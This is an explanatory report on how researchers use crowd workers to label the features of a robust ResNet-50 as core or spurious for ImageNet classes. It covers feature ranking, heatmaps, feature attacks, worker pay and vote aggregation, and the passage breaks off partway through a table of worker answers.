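# Crowdsourced labeling of core and spurious neural features in ImageNet classifiers

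## ImageNet classifiers, background cues and neural features

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "otter" or "volcano". It can recognize the class from the object itself, such as an otter's fur, or from something that usually appears near the object, such as the water around the otter. Crowdsourced labeling of neural features is a way to find out which patterns a network has learned. Researchers take single units near the network's output, collect the photographs that activate each unit most, and ask paid online workers whether the unit responds to the object or to its surroundings. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced the method. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification.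 Workers in that study attributed 630 of 5,000 patterns to the surroundings.

### ImageNet and its labels

ImageNet dates from 2009. Its builders gathered photographs from Flickr and web search engines and sorted them under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm that each photograph showed the named object. Most research uses ImageNet-1k, a subset fixed for a 2012 competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the subset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, and most have about 1,300. Each class also has 50 validation images and 100 test images. The organizers did not release the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000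 validation images.

Every ImageNet image has exactly one label, though many show more than one thing. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15 to 21 percent of validation images contain objects from several ImageNet classes. One picture labeled "computer mouse" has objects from at least eleven other classes. The label also doesn't specify which part of the picture it refers to, and the classification benchmark doesn't test whether an algorithm has learned an object's appearance or its context. To test this, the organizers added a task in 2011 in which the algorithm must draw a box around the object.

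### From image to class score

A typical classifier runs an image through many layers and ends with a short list of numbers in its second-to-last, or penultimate, layer. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 of them. Each is the value of one unit, averaged over all positions in the image, and this report calls each unit a neural feature. The last layer does nothing more than weight these values and add them up. In a form close to that of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, who leave out a constant term because it hardly matters, the score of class $c$ is

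$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the value of feature $k$ on this image and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that training has given feature $k$ for class $c$. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

A toy network with three features and two classes shows what can go wrong. The numbers are invented.

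| Feature | Weight for otter | Weight for marmot | Value, otter swimming | Value, otter on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Water | 0.8 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |

For the swimming otter, the otter score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4 and the marmot score is 2.8 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.3. The softmax gives "otter" a probability of about 98 percent. When the same animal is on grass, the fur value is unchanged, but the otter score falls to 3.0 + 0 + 0.2 = 3.2 and the marmot score rises to 2.8 + 0 + 1.2 = 4.0. The network now predicts "marmot", and the probability of "otter" drops to 31 percent.

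Because the score is a plain sum, one can see how much each feature contributed. In the first picture, water contributed 2.4 of the 5.4 points. Audits of single units depend on being able to separate the contributions in this way.

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on the training images. If most otter photographs contain water and most other photographs do not, a positive weight from water to "otter" reduces the error, and so does a positive weight from fur. The class label does not distinguish between the two. Singla and colleagues point out that single-label training in general gives the network no information about which patterns are essential to a class and which merely accompany it.

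*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate them, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, so it had learned location. No test with the original arrangement could have shown this, because all three rules give the right answers there. The paper's real-world example is a classifier that recognizes cows on grassland but fails on cows at a beach.

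ImageNet's validation images are like that first test. The organizers collected them up to three years after the training images but with much the same procedure, so the tendency to photograph otters in water will appear in both sets. Suppose 45 of the 50 otter validation images contain water. A classifier that gets those 45 right but fails on every otter on dry land would still score 90 percent. The two sets have some differences. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in training and entirely of kayaks in validation. But such differences are accidental and don't systematically separate objects from their usual surroundings.

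### Background swaps as an early measurement

Measuring a classifier's reliance on background requires breaking the correlation between objects and their backgrounds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early attempt in *Noise or Signal*. They built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images each. They used a segmentation algorithm to cut the object out of each image, then pasted it onto a background from another image. The new background came from the same class in the Mixed-Same test set and from a random class in Mixed-Rand.

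Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images both have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between the two sets isolates the effect of a mismatched background. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3 percent on Mixed-Same and 76.3 percent on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6 points. The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on images from the nine classes.

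Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on images with the object removed. These networks reached roughly 40 to 50 percent accuracy, compared with 11 percent for guessing, so backgrounds evidently contain a good deal of information about the class. Ordinary classifiers may not use all of it, since the ImageNet-trained networks got only 12 to 21 percent right when shown backgrounds alone. Some of the signal also came from outside the background, because the removed box reveals the object's size. Even a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23 percent on the background-only images.

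In the same study, networks trained on the unaltered nine-class images needed the background to classify about 35 percent of test images correctly. For 87.5 percent of the cut-out objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. This figure comes from a search for the worst case, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. On average, more accurate networks had smaller gaps, which the researchers considered promising.

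The effect was still present six years later. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models and found that accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when the pasted-in background came from the most dissimilar classes than when it came from the most similar. When the object was painted out of the image, six representative models still named it 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing among 1,000 classes. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used one group of classifiers to choose the most damaging assignment of eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 43.7 percent accuracy with that assignment and 50.3 percent with random ones. Most of the drop came from airplanes on building backgrounds and trucks on sea backgrounds.

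Background swaps show roughly how much the surroundings affect a classifier's predictions, but not which part of the surroundings is responsible. An otter's background may contain water, reeds and a riverbank, and the swap replaces all of them at once.

### Core and spurious features

The audits sort individual visual patterns into two groups. Singla and Feizi call a pattern core for a class if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it. Their standard example of a spurious feature is fingers for the class "band aid". In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) give the example of water for the class "otter". The otter's fur would be a core feature.

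The same pattern can be core for one class and spurious for another. Water is spurious for "otter" and core for "lakeshore". One neural feature that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Another that seems to respond to mountains is spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley". Each label therefore applies to a class-feature pair, meaning one neural feature considered for one class.

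A feature is spurious here if it is not part of the object, even if it appears in the foreground or helps identify the object. Fingers, for example, are often in the foreground, right next to the bandage. Singla and colleagues also count the flame of a matchstick as spurious, though a bright flame can hide the match itself, and the flame is then good evidence that a match is there. People use context in the same way when an object is blurred or half hidden. Whether a classifier relies too heavily on a spurious feature is a separate question that needs its own test. The line between core and spurious features is also not always easy to draw. It is unclear, for example, whether a flame is part of a lighter.

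### Labeling neurons instead of images

Before these audits, a researcher who suspected a classifier of relying on context usually had to guess a cue, such as grass for cows, then pay people to mark it in a large set of images or collect new photographs without it. This is impractical for 1,000 classes because nobody can list in advance every cue that might accompany each one. Wang and colleagues point out that people cannot take in a million images at once, and that a network may not use the same patterns a person would. Marking is also expensive, since checking the whole training set for a single cue takes 1.28 million judgments.

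The list of possible cues can instead come from the network's neural features, so no one has to think of a cue such as water beforehand. Each feature has an activation value for every image. If a person can tell from a handful of strongly activating images that a feature responds to water, that judgment is also evidence about the other images on which the feature is high. With five features for each of 1,000 classes, there are 5,000 class-feature pairs to label.

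This only works if a person can recognize what a feature responds to, which is often impossible in an ordinary network. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed that they could give a photograph almost the same penultimate-layer values as a completely different picture while barely changing how it looked. When they changed an image to maximize a single feature, the result tended to look meaningless.

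Adversarial training largely repairs this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the small change $\delta$ to image $x$ that maximizes the error $L$ on the true label $y$. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the error on these altered images small. In practice, each training step first alters the images and then trains the network on them. The set $\Delta$ limits how large the change may be. Engstrom and colleagues allowed changes with a Euclidean length of at most 3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is less than 1 percent of the range per value. People barely notice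 changes of that size. Training a network to be insensitive to them too pushes it toward patterns closer to those people see, and raising one of its features did produce recognizable things such as stripes or red limbs.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, in this case by about 18 percentage points. In the same study, a standard ResNet-50 classified 76.1 percent of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.1 percent under attack. The adversarially trained version, or robust model, classified 57.9 percent correctly on clean images and 35.2 percent under attack. People label the features of the robust model, so a pattern they find is at first only a candidate for what other classifiers use.

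Three papers from a group around Soheil Feizi at the University of Maryland combine these ideas. Sahil Singla and Feizi posted *Salient ImageNet*, which covers 232 classes, in October 2021 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. In March 2022, they and Mazda Moayeri added the remaining 768 classes and released Salient ImageNet-1M, a dataset that marks where the labeled patterns lie in more than a million images. *Spuriosity Rankings* followed in December 2022, with Wenxiao Wang and Moayeri as lead authors. It uses the same 5,000 labels to sort the images within a class, from those with the strongest spurious cues to those without them.

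## How features are chosen and made visible to annotators

The audits take their features from a robust ResNet-50, trained with the same limit of 3 on image changes that Engstrom and colleagues used. Its 2,048 features and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 2,048,000 class-feature pairs, far too many for people to review. Each feature is also just one number per image, and annotators can't tell from a number that a feature represents water, for example. The researchers therefore first had to cut the pairs down to a few thousand and turn each remaining feature into pictures.

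### Ranking features by their contribution

Singla and Feizi rank the features of a class by how much each one adds to the class score. They collect the training images that the robust model assigns to the class, average each feature over those images, and multiply the average by the feature's weight for the class. The result is the feature importance:

$$I_{c,k} = w_{c,k}\,\bar{r}_k(c)$$

Here $\bar{r}_k(c)$ is the average value of feature $k$ on images predicted as class $c$, and $w_{c,k}$ is the weight from the score formula. Since the score is a sum, the importances of all 2,048 features add up to these images' average score for class $c$, minus the constant term.

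The following numbers are invented and extend the toy otter network.

| Feature | Weight for otter | Average on images predicted "otter" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Water | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Whiskers | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The whiskers feature has the largest weight but is rarely active, so it adds little on average. The water feature has the highest average activation but a smaller weight than fur. An auditor with time for only two features would look at fur and water.

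Importance is calculated for one class at a time, while the prediction depends on which class has the highest score. In the toy network, fur had almost the same weight for "marmot" (1.4) as for "otter" (1.5), so at its average value of 2.0 it put the otter only 0.2 points ahead of the marmot. Water had a weight of −0.5 for "marmot", and at its average value it put the otter 3.25 points ahead. So the top-ranked feature is not always the one that decides between two similar classes. The formula also misses evidence against a class, because feature values in a ResNet-50 are never negative and a feature with a negative weight therefore can't have a positive importance.

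Singla and Feizi keep the five highest-ranking features per class because inspecting all 2,048 would be impractical. Their results suggest that five is not a natural cutoff. In the 232 classes they studied first, workers judged at least 19 features spurious at each of the five ranks, with more at the fourth and fifth than at any of the first three. They write that a more thorough analysis may need more than five features per class.

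### Barlow: choosing features by the model's errors

The method grew out of an error-analysis tool that Sahil Singla worked on during an internship at Microsoft Research. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) named the tool Barlow, after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. The tool uses the same kind of robust ResNet-50 but looks for features that are associated with a classifier's mistakes.

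For each class, the researchers gather either all images with that label or all images that the classifier assigns to it, and mark each image as right or wrong. They then compute the mutual information between each feature $R_k$ and the error mark $E$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(R_k; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid R_k)$$

$H(E)$ is the uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong on an image, and $H(E \mid R_k)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the feature's value is known. The 20 features with the highest mutual information are used to build a decision tree, at most three splits deep, which separates groups of images where the classifier makes many errors from groups where it makes few.

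An ordinary ResNet-50, for example, misclassified 30.9 percent of the images labeled "purse." Among the images where one feature was low, the error rate was 41.8 percent, and these images accounted for 64 percent of all the errors. The pictures suggested that the feature responds to buckles, so the classifier apparently has trouble with purses that don't have one. Because a buckle is part of a purse, the researchers call such a feature overemphasized rather than spurious. Users of Barlow have to tell the two kinds of feature apart themselves.

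Singla and Feizi object that this kind of selection misses cues that lead to correct answers. Suppose a classifier recognizes otters by the water, and every otter photograph shows water. The classifier then makes few mistakes, and they have other causes, so the water feature carries little information about them. If it makes no mistakes, $H(E)$ is zero and so is the mutual information of every feature. Feature importance doesn't depend on errors. For "hippopotamus", workers judged the most important feature to be spurious, although an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 97.8 percent of the training images correctly.

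To see whether engineers could use Barlow, its developers held one-hour sessions with 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft. Each participant looked at decision trees for two groups of images, described the features behind the splits, judged whether those features were spurious, and said how they would fix the errors. One recognized a hair detector in a tree for seat belts. All 14 could describe the features in at least one of their two groups, and ten could do so in both. These figures are somewhat inflated because the first group always came from a preselected set whose main features crowd workers had found easy to describe. Participants who struggled wanted to see more than five example images, and some of them had a feature that seemed to represent two things at once, such as sky and wires. A later audit by experts replaces single units with principal components, which are combinations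 of many units.

### Wong and colleagues: a classifier with fewer features

A different way to shorten the list is to make the classifier itself use fewer features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features but fitted a new final layer on top of them. Besides the prediction error, the fit minimizes a penalty on the weights $\beta$, known as the elastic net:

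$$\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big]$$

The second term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it comes from that term. For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

The table gives the percent accuracy with all features, with only the ten features that have the largest weights for each class, and with all features except those ten.

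| Network and final layer | All features | Top ten only | All except top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original layer | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Ordinary, sparse layer | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Robust, original layer | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| Robust, sparse layer | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |

The third row matters for the ImageNet audits, which label the features of a robust network with its original layer. When limited to ten features per class, such a network loses more than half of its accuracy, and it is more accurate with all its other features than with those ten. Wong and colleagues ranked features by weight size, so the figures don't carry over exactly to a ranking by importance. Still, five features per class can hardly cover everything a robust network uses, so the audits probably miss many lower-ranked spurious features.

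Wong and colleagues ran a study on Mechanical Turk to test whether a sparse layer is easier to understand. Workers saw visualizations of five features that the classifier uses for some class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then picked which of three photographs the classifier would match most strongly to that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 36 percent for the original dense layer, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Part of the difference is expected, because five features make up a good share of a sparse layer but a tiny share of a dense one.

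Another of their studies is closer to the later audits. Workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activate the same feature, along with the class names. They said whether the photographs shared a visual pattern, described the pattern in their own words, and judged for each class whether it was part of the object or the surroundings. The researchers used two classes because photographs from a single class have many things in common, most of which don't activate the feature. They also checked some answers by editing images. For example, adding a chain-link fence to a picture changed the sparse classifier's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel".

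This task didn't show workers where in the image to look. Singla and Feizi point out that photographs from two classes can also have several things in common, so a worker may describe a pattern that has nothing to do with the feature. This seems right, and it is the main reason they highlight regions in their own study. Their claim that the method can't analyze the failures of ordinary, non-robust models seems too strong, since Wong and colleagues also fitted a sparse layer to an ordinary ResNet-50 and report that their workers found correlations in standard ImageNet classifiers. A fairer objection is that replacing the final layer makes the network slightly different from the one people use.

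### Photographs, activation maps and feature attacks

For each class-feature pair, annotators in the ImageNet audits see three sets of pictures, all based on the same five photographs. These photographs have the highest value of the feature among the images that the robust model assigns to the class. They are often enough to identify what the feature responds to, but five photographs of animals outdoors may all contain ground, water and sky, and annotators then cannot tell which of these it is.

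The neural activation map shows workers where in the image to look for the feature. For each unit, a ResNet-50 computes a coarse grid of values, usually 7 by 7, and then averages them into one number. Each cell in the grid corresponds to a region of the image. The researchers make the map by rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarging the grid to the size of the image. They show it to workers as a heatmap laid over the photograph, with red for the highest values. In the example with ground, water and sky, the red area covers the ground.

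Since the grid is coarse, the edges of the red area are blurry. Each map is also scaled separately, so its highest point is always 1, even when the feature is barely active. This hardly matters for the five strongest images, but a red area in a weakly activating image means much less.

Sometimes the red area covers two things at once. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, it includes both a cougar and the wires in front of it. For such cases they add the feature attack, which changes the photograph $x$ to make the feature as large as possible:

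$$\max_{x'} \; r_k(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

The procedure is gradient ascent. Each step computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature, then moves all pixels in the direction that increases it. Singla and Feizi take 25 steps of size 40. In the attacked images, the wires become more prominent and the cougar does not, so the feature responds to wires. In a similar example from Barlow, a monkey's body, tail and face are highlighted in red in different photographs, and the attack brings out the limbs and tail.

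The limit $\rho$ is 500, which is very loose. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they did in Engstrom and colleagues' adversarial training, two color images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most about 388 apart, so the limit doesn't restrict how much the attack can change the photograph. The result stays recognizable only because the model is robust.

In the Barlow study, crowd workers judged how useful these pictures are. The study used ten features from each of 120 groups of images with high, middling and low error rates, which gave 1,200 sets of pictures. On Mechanical Turk, 312 workers described the features, with about five workers per feature, and rated how easy this was and how confident they were. For more than 800 features, the average ratings of both ease and confidence were above 3. Of the 5,971 answers, 43 percent named the heatmap as the most useful view, 18 percent the feature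 attack, 32 percent both, and 7 percent neither.

Workers in the Salient ImageNet study seem to have used the attacks even less. The instructions used "highlighted" for the heatmaps and "amplified" for the attacks, and let workers ignore the attacks unless the red area covered several objects. The workers' written reasons contain "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times, so most labels are probably based on the photographs and heatmaps.

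All three displays work best for patterns that appear in a specific part of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss cues such as a person's gender or race, which neither a heatmap nor an attack can show clearly.

### How well people can predict a unit

A worker who finds a feature easy to describe may still misunderstand it. A stricter test is whether people who have seen a unit's reference images can predict how it responds to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in a controlled setting with the image classifier Inception V1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then had to pick which of two new photographs strongly activates it.

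With photographs as references, the ten participants in the main experiment were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimized to activate the unit as much as possible, they were right 82 percent of the time and took almost four seconds longer. A further experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and laypeople, which is encouraging for a method that relies on crowd workers.

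When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73 percent for photographs and 65 percent for synthetic images. Participants tended to do better with nine reference images than with one, and they also tended to do better when they saw images that activate the unit least. The workers in the ImageNet audits saw five strongly activating images and no weakly activating ones, but they also had heatmaps, which Borowski and colleagues didn't test.

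*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on Mechanical Turk with 767 units from nine networks, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. With synthetic images, people did significantly better on this network than on an ordinary ResNet-50. But photographs were still far more useful than synthetic images. With photographs, people scored about 80 percent on all nine networks, with few significant differences between them.

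This weakens the case for robust features a little, because much of the evidence that they are easier to interpret comes from optimized images, and workers in the audits relied mostly on photographs with heatmaps. However, Zimmermann and colleagues showed no heatmaps and drew their units from many layers, while the audits use only the penultimate one. Neither study compares ordinary and robust penultimate features using all three displays, which would settle the question.

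### When synthetic images mislead

Optimized images are hard to read and, more seriously, may maximize a unit's activation in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated patterns while its behavior on photographs stays almost the same. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered network.

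Researchers made a feature visualization for each class of Inception V1, fed it back into the network, and recorded which units it activated in each layer. If the visualization of "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, a visualization's activations resembled those of photographs from its own class about as little as those of photographs from other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

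The paper also has a mathematical argument. Suppose all one knows about a unit $f$ is which images give its lowest and highest values, and what those values are. One can always guess the midpoint for every other image, and the error is then at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of interpreting the two extremes guarantees anything better, even if one knows that $f$ is part of a neural network. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes that behaves differently in between. This worst-case result doesn't show that the extremes are usually so uninformative for real units. It does support using feature visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well.

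The audits predate this advice but are largely consistent with it. Unlike the visualizations in these experiments, feature attacks start from a real photograph instead of noise and use a robust network. Whether they would pass the same check is unknown. If they failed, few labels would probably change, because workers rarely mentioned the attacks.

### Beyond the strongest activations

Photographs have a related weakness, since the five that workers see are also extremes. The prediction test on Mechanical Turk first used new photographs that activate a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and later from the 95th and 85th, while keeping the same extreme references. Even moving to the 99th percentile sharply reduced accuracy, and with synthetic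 references people did little better than guessing.

Understanding a unit only at its extreme activations can leave most of its effect on the classifier unexplained. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured this effect in an ordinary ResNet-50 by setting one unit at a time to zero and recording how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each of the 50,000 validation images. For units in the last group of layers, the 15 images with the highest activation accounted for 0.3 percent of the total effect. The top 10 percent of images accounted for 39 percent, and the lower half for about 15 percent.

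A unit can also respond to more than one concept. Oikarinen and Weng describe one that activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector.

The audits have some protection against this, because workers see the images that activate a unit most strongly within one class, not across the whole dataset. If the network uses this unit to recognize a breed of dog, workers will see dogs of that breed, however strongly those dogs activate it. It is still uncertain whether the pattern in the top five photographs of a class is also the one that matters in the other thousand or so. In later checks, crowd workers found that the activation maps usually stay on the same pattern in the top 5 to 20 percent of a class, but most of the class remains unexamined.

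*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the problem in terms of information retrieval. Checking whether the most activating images contain a pattern measures only recall, here the share of those images that contain it. It doesn't measure how many images with the pattern fail to activate the unit. A feature that responds only to blue, rippling water would pass as a water feature, and an otter in a muddy river would then count as an otter without water.

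A complete test would involve asking people about every image and correlating their answers with the unit's activations. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, with three workers per image. At that rate, 5,000 class-feature pairs would cost $3 million. The paper also presents a method that costs about 150 times less, or roughly $20,000 for the same 5,000 pairs. Most of the saving comes from showing workers mainly images that a vision-language model predicts will be informative, then correcting for the uneven sample. The rest comes from a better way of combining votes, which matters because workers gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time even for clear concepts such as "lizard". This method didn't exist when the ImageNet audits took place.

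### What a robust model says about other models

Few people deploy adversarially trained classifiers, because they are less accurate. The labels are therefore useful mainly if ordinary classifiers respond to the same patterns. Singla, Nushi and colleagues write that when the classifier under study is not the adversarially trained one, the features describe the data and are not necessarily part of what the classifier computes.

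Barlow's results give some idea of how well robust features describe other models. A decision tree was counted as finding a substantial cluster of errors in a class if the cluster contained more than 20 percent of the class's errors and had an error rate more than 10 points above the class average. With images grouped by label, trees with one split found such a cluster in 98 percent of classes for the robust model and 60 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With images grouped by prediction, the figures were 79 and 21 percent. So a single robust feature is more informative about the errors of its own network than about those of another. Trees with three levels found clusters in 90 percent of classes for both models when images were grouped by label, and in 80 and 65 percent when they were grouped by prediction. Robust features evidently contain a good deal of information about an ordinary classifier's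 errors, though it may take several features to extract it. The robust model also makes more errors, which may make clusters easier to find.

Wang and colleagues defend using a single robust model by arguing that the training data, not the model, determine which patterns predict a class. Nearly all models should then pick up the strongest patterns, and the biases they measured in 89 models are indeed strongly correlated across classes. They concede that the method finds only some of the spurious features and misses any pattern that other models respond to but the robust one does not. They expect these missed patterns to be mostly the imperceptible ones that adversarial training removes.

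Their last argument is that adversarially trained models rely more on spurious features than ordinary models do, so any bias in the method would more likely make it miss core features than spurious ones, which suits a search for spurious features. But if the adversarially trained model does rely more on them, workers may judge a larger share of its top features spurious than they would for an ordinary classifier, which makes the totals harder to interpret.

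### New datasets without new adversarial training

Adversarial training takes more computation than any other step of the method, and it is difficult when data are scarce. Wang and colleagues found that it is often unnecessary for new classes. They keep the robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet unchanged, run the new images through it, and train only a new final layer, which takes minutes. Feature importance, activation maps and feature attacks then work as before.

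The method was tried on three datasets, including Waterbirds, which deliberately pairs water birds with water backgrounds and land birds with land backgrounds. Several of the important features responded entirely to the background, as they should if the method works. The images with the lowest values for these features showed the opposite pairing, such as water birds on land.

The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, was to tell blond from brown hair. Researchers usually use this dataset to study a correlation between hair color and gender. Wang and colleagues found features that respond to the face instead of the hair. The people in the most strongly activating images appeared to be of one race and those in the least activating images of another, so a classifier might come to associate brown skin with brown hair. Singla and Feizi had warned that the displays might miss cues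 like race. Here the heatmap showed only that the feature responds to faces. The contrast between the highest and lowest images, which the ImageNet workers did not have, suggested what about the faces mattered.

UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, was not designed to contain spurious correlations. The researchers found at least one spurious feature among the 15 most important for every class. The spurious features included a suit and tie for "male", the color pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian".

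The new classifiers were fairly accurate on hair color (95.3 percent) and gender (86.5 percent), less so on Waterbirds (77.6 percent), and weak on race (66.7 percent with five classes). A network trained from scratch on faces would probably do better on race and might use other cues. The shortcut can find only patterns for which the ImageNet model already has a feature. When it finds one, it shows with little effort what a classifier might learn from a dataset, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern belongs to the class.

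## The question put to crowd workers and how votes become labels

Singla and Feizi asked Mechanical Turk workers to look at the images for each class-feature pair and decide whether the feature's pattern belongs to the object. Singla and colleagues reused the same task for the remaining ImageNet classes. Workers saw one pair at a time, on a page with two side-by-side panels and a short questionnaire.

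### What the workers saw

The left panel showed the feature using the five photographs, their heatmaps (labeled "highlighted visual attributes"), and the feature attacks (labeled "amplified visual attributes"). The right panel described the class, with its names and definition from WordNet, a broader category, links to Wikipedia, and three photographs from the validation set. Workers needed this description because many ImageNet names are obscure or misleading. An "admiral" is a butterfly, a "sorrel" is a horse, and few people know that coucals and jacamars are birds.

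In the questionnaire, workers judged whether the visual attribute on the left was part of the main object, a separate object, or the background. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and had to give a written reason to complete the task.

The "separate object" answer covers foreground cues such as the fingers next to a band aid. Singla and Feizi fault earlier work on backgrounds for ignoring such cues. Workers could not answer "unclear", though the researchers offered that option in a later task for checking the heatmaps. Someone who saw a red area spread over both a cougar and the wires in front of it had to choose between them.

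The five photographs on the left could also include misclassified images, because they came from the images that the robust model assigns to the class, whatever their true label. Singla and colleagues show a fireboat that the robust model misclassifies as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. If such an image were among the top five for "airship", the worker would look for an airship that isn't there. The strongest images for an important feature probably include few such errors, but the papers give no count.

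### Pay, workload and quality control

Workers earned $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour on average, slightly above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. At that rate, they completed about 80 tasks an hour, spending about 45 seconds on each. In that time a worker had to look at 15 pictures of the feature, read a description of the class, choose an answer and write a reason, so probably few read the Wikipedia articles.

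Five workers judged each of the 5,000 pairs, for a total of 25,000 answers. At $0.10 each, the answers cost $2,500 before Amazon's fees and took a little over 300 hours of work. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with a suitable interface, one person needs no more than 30 to 40 seconds to inspect a class, so a single researcher could inspect all 1,000 classes in about ten hours. The crowd took almost 19 minutes per class because five people looked at every feature and each had to write something.

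In the second round, which covered 768 classes, 137 workers completed about 140 tasks each. This matches the 19,200 answers needed to get five for each of 3,840 pairs. The average worker spent less than two hours on the study and earned about $14. The workload in the first round is less clear. Singla and Feizi report that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, or about 1,160 in total. That equals the number of pairs, but five answers per pair would have required 5,800 tasks.

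Workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks on the platform, with at least 95 percent of their work approved by earlier clients. The researchers also rejected short and generic reasons. This discourages random clicking, since a careless worker still has to write a plausible sentence each time. The filter isn't strict, though, because Singla and Feizi include "Focus is on the bird" among their example reasons. The papers describe no test questions with known answers, which would have shown how often workers were right.

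### From five votes to one label

A pair is labeled spurious if at least three of the five workers chose "separate object" or "background", and core if at least three chose "main object". Because the rule merges two of the answers, five votes cannot tie. The confidence ratings do not affect the label.

Wang and colleagues print all five answers for one pair, the class "alpine ibex" and its third most important feature, feature 389. The reasons below are paraphrased.

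| Answer | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 4 | The focus is on the leg and head of the ibex |
| Background | 3 | The ibex is the main object, but the focus is on the background |
| Background | 5 | The focus is on the mountain behind the ibex |
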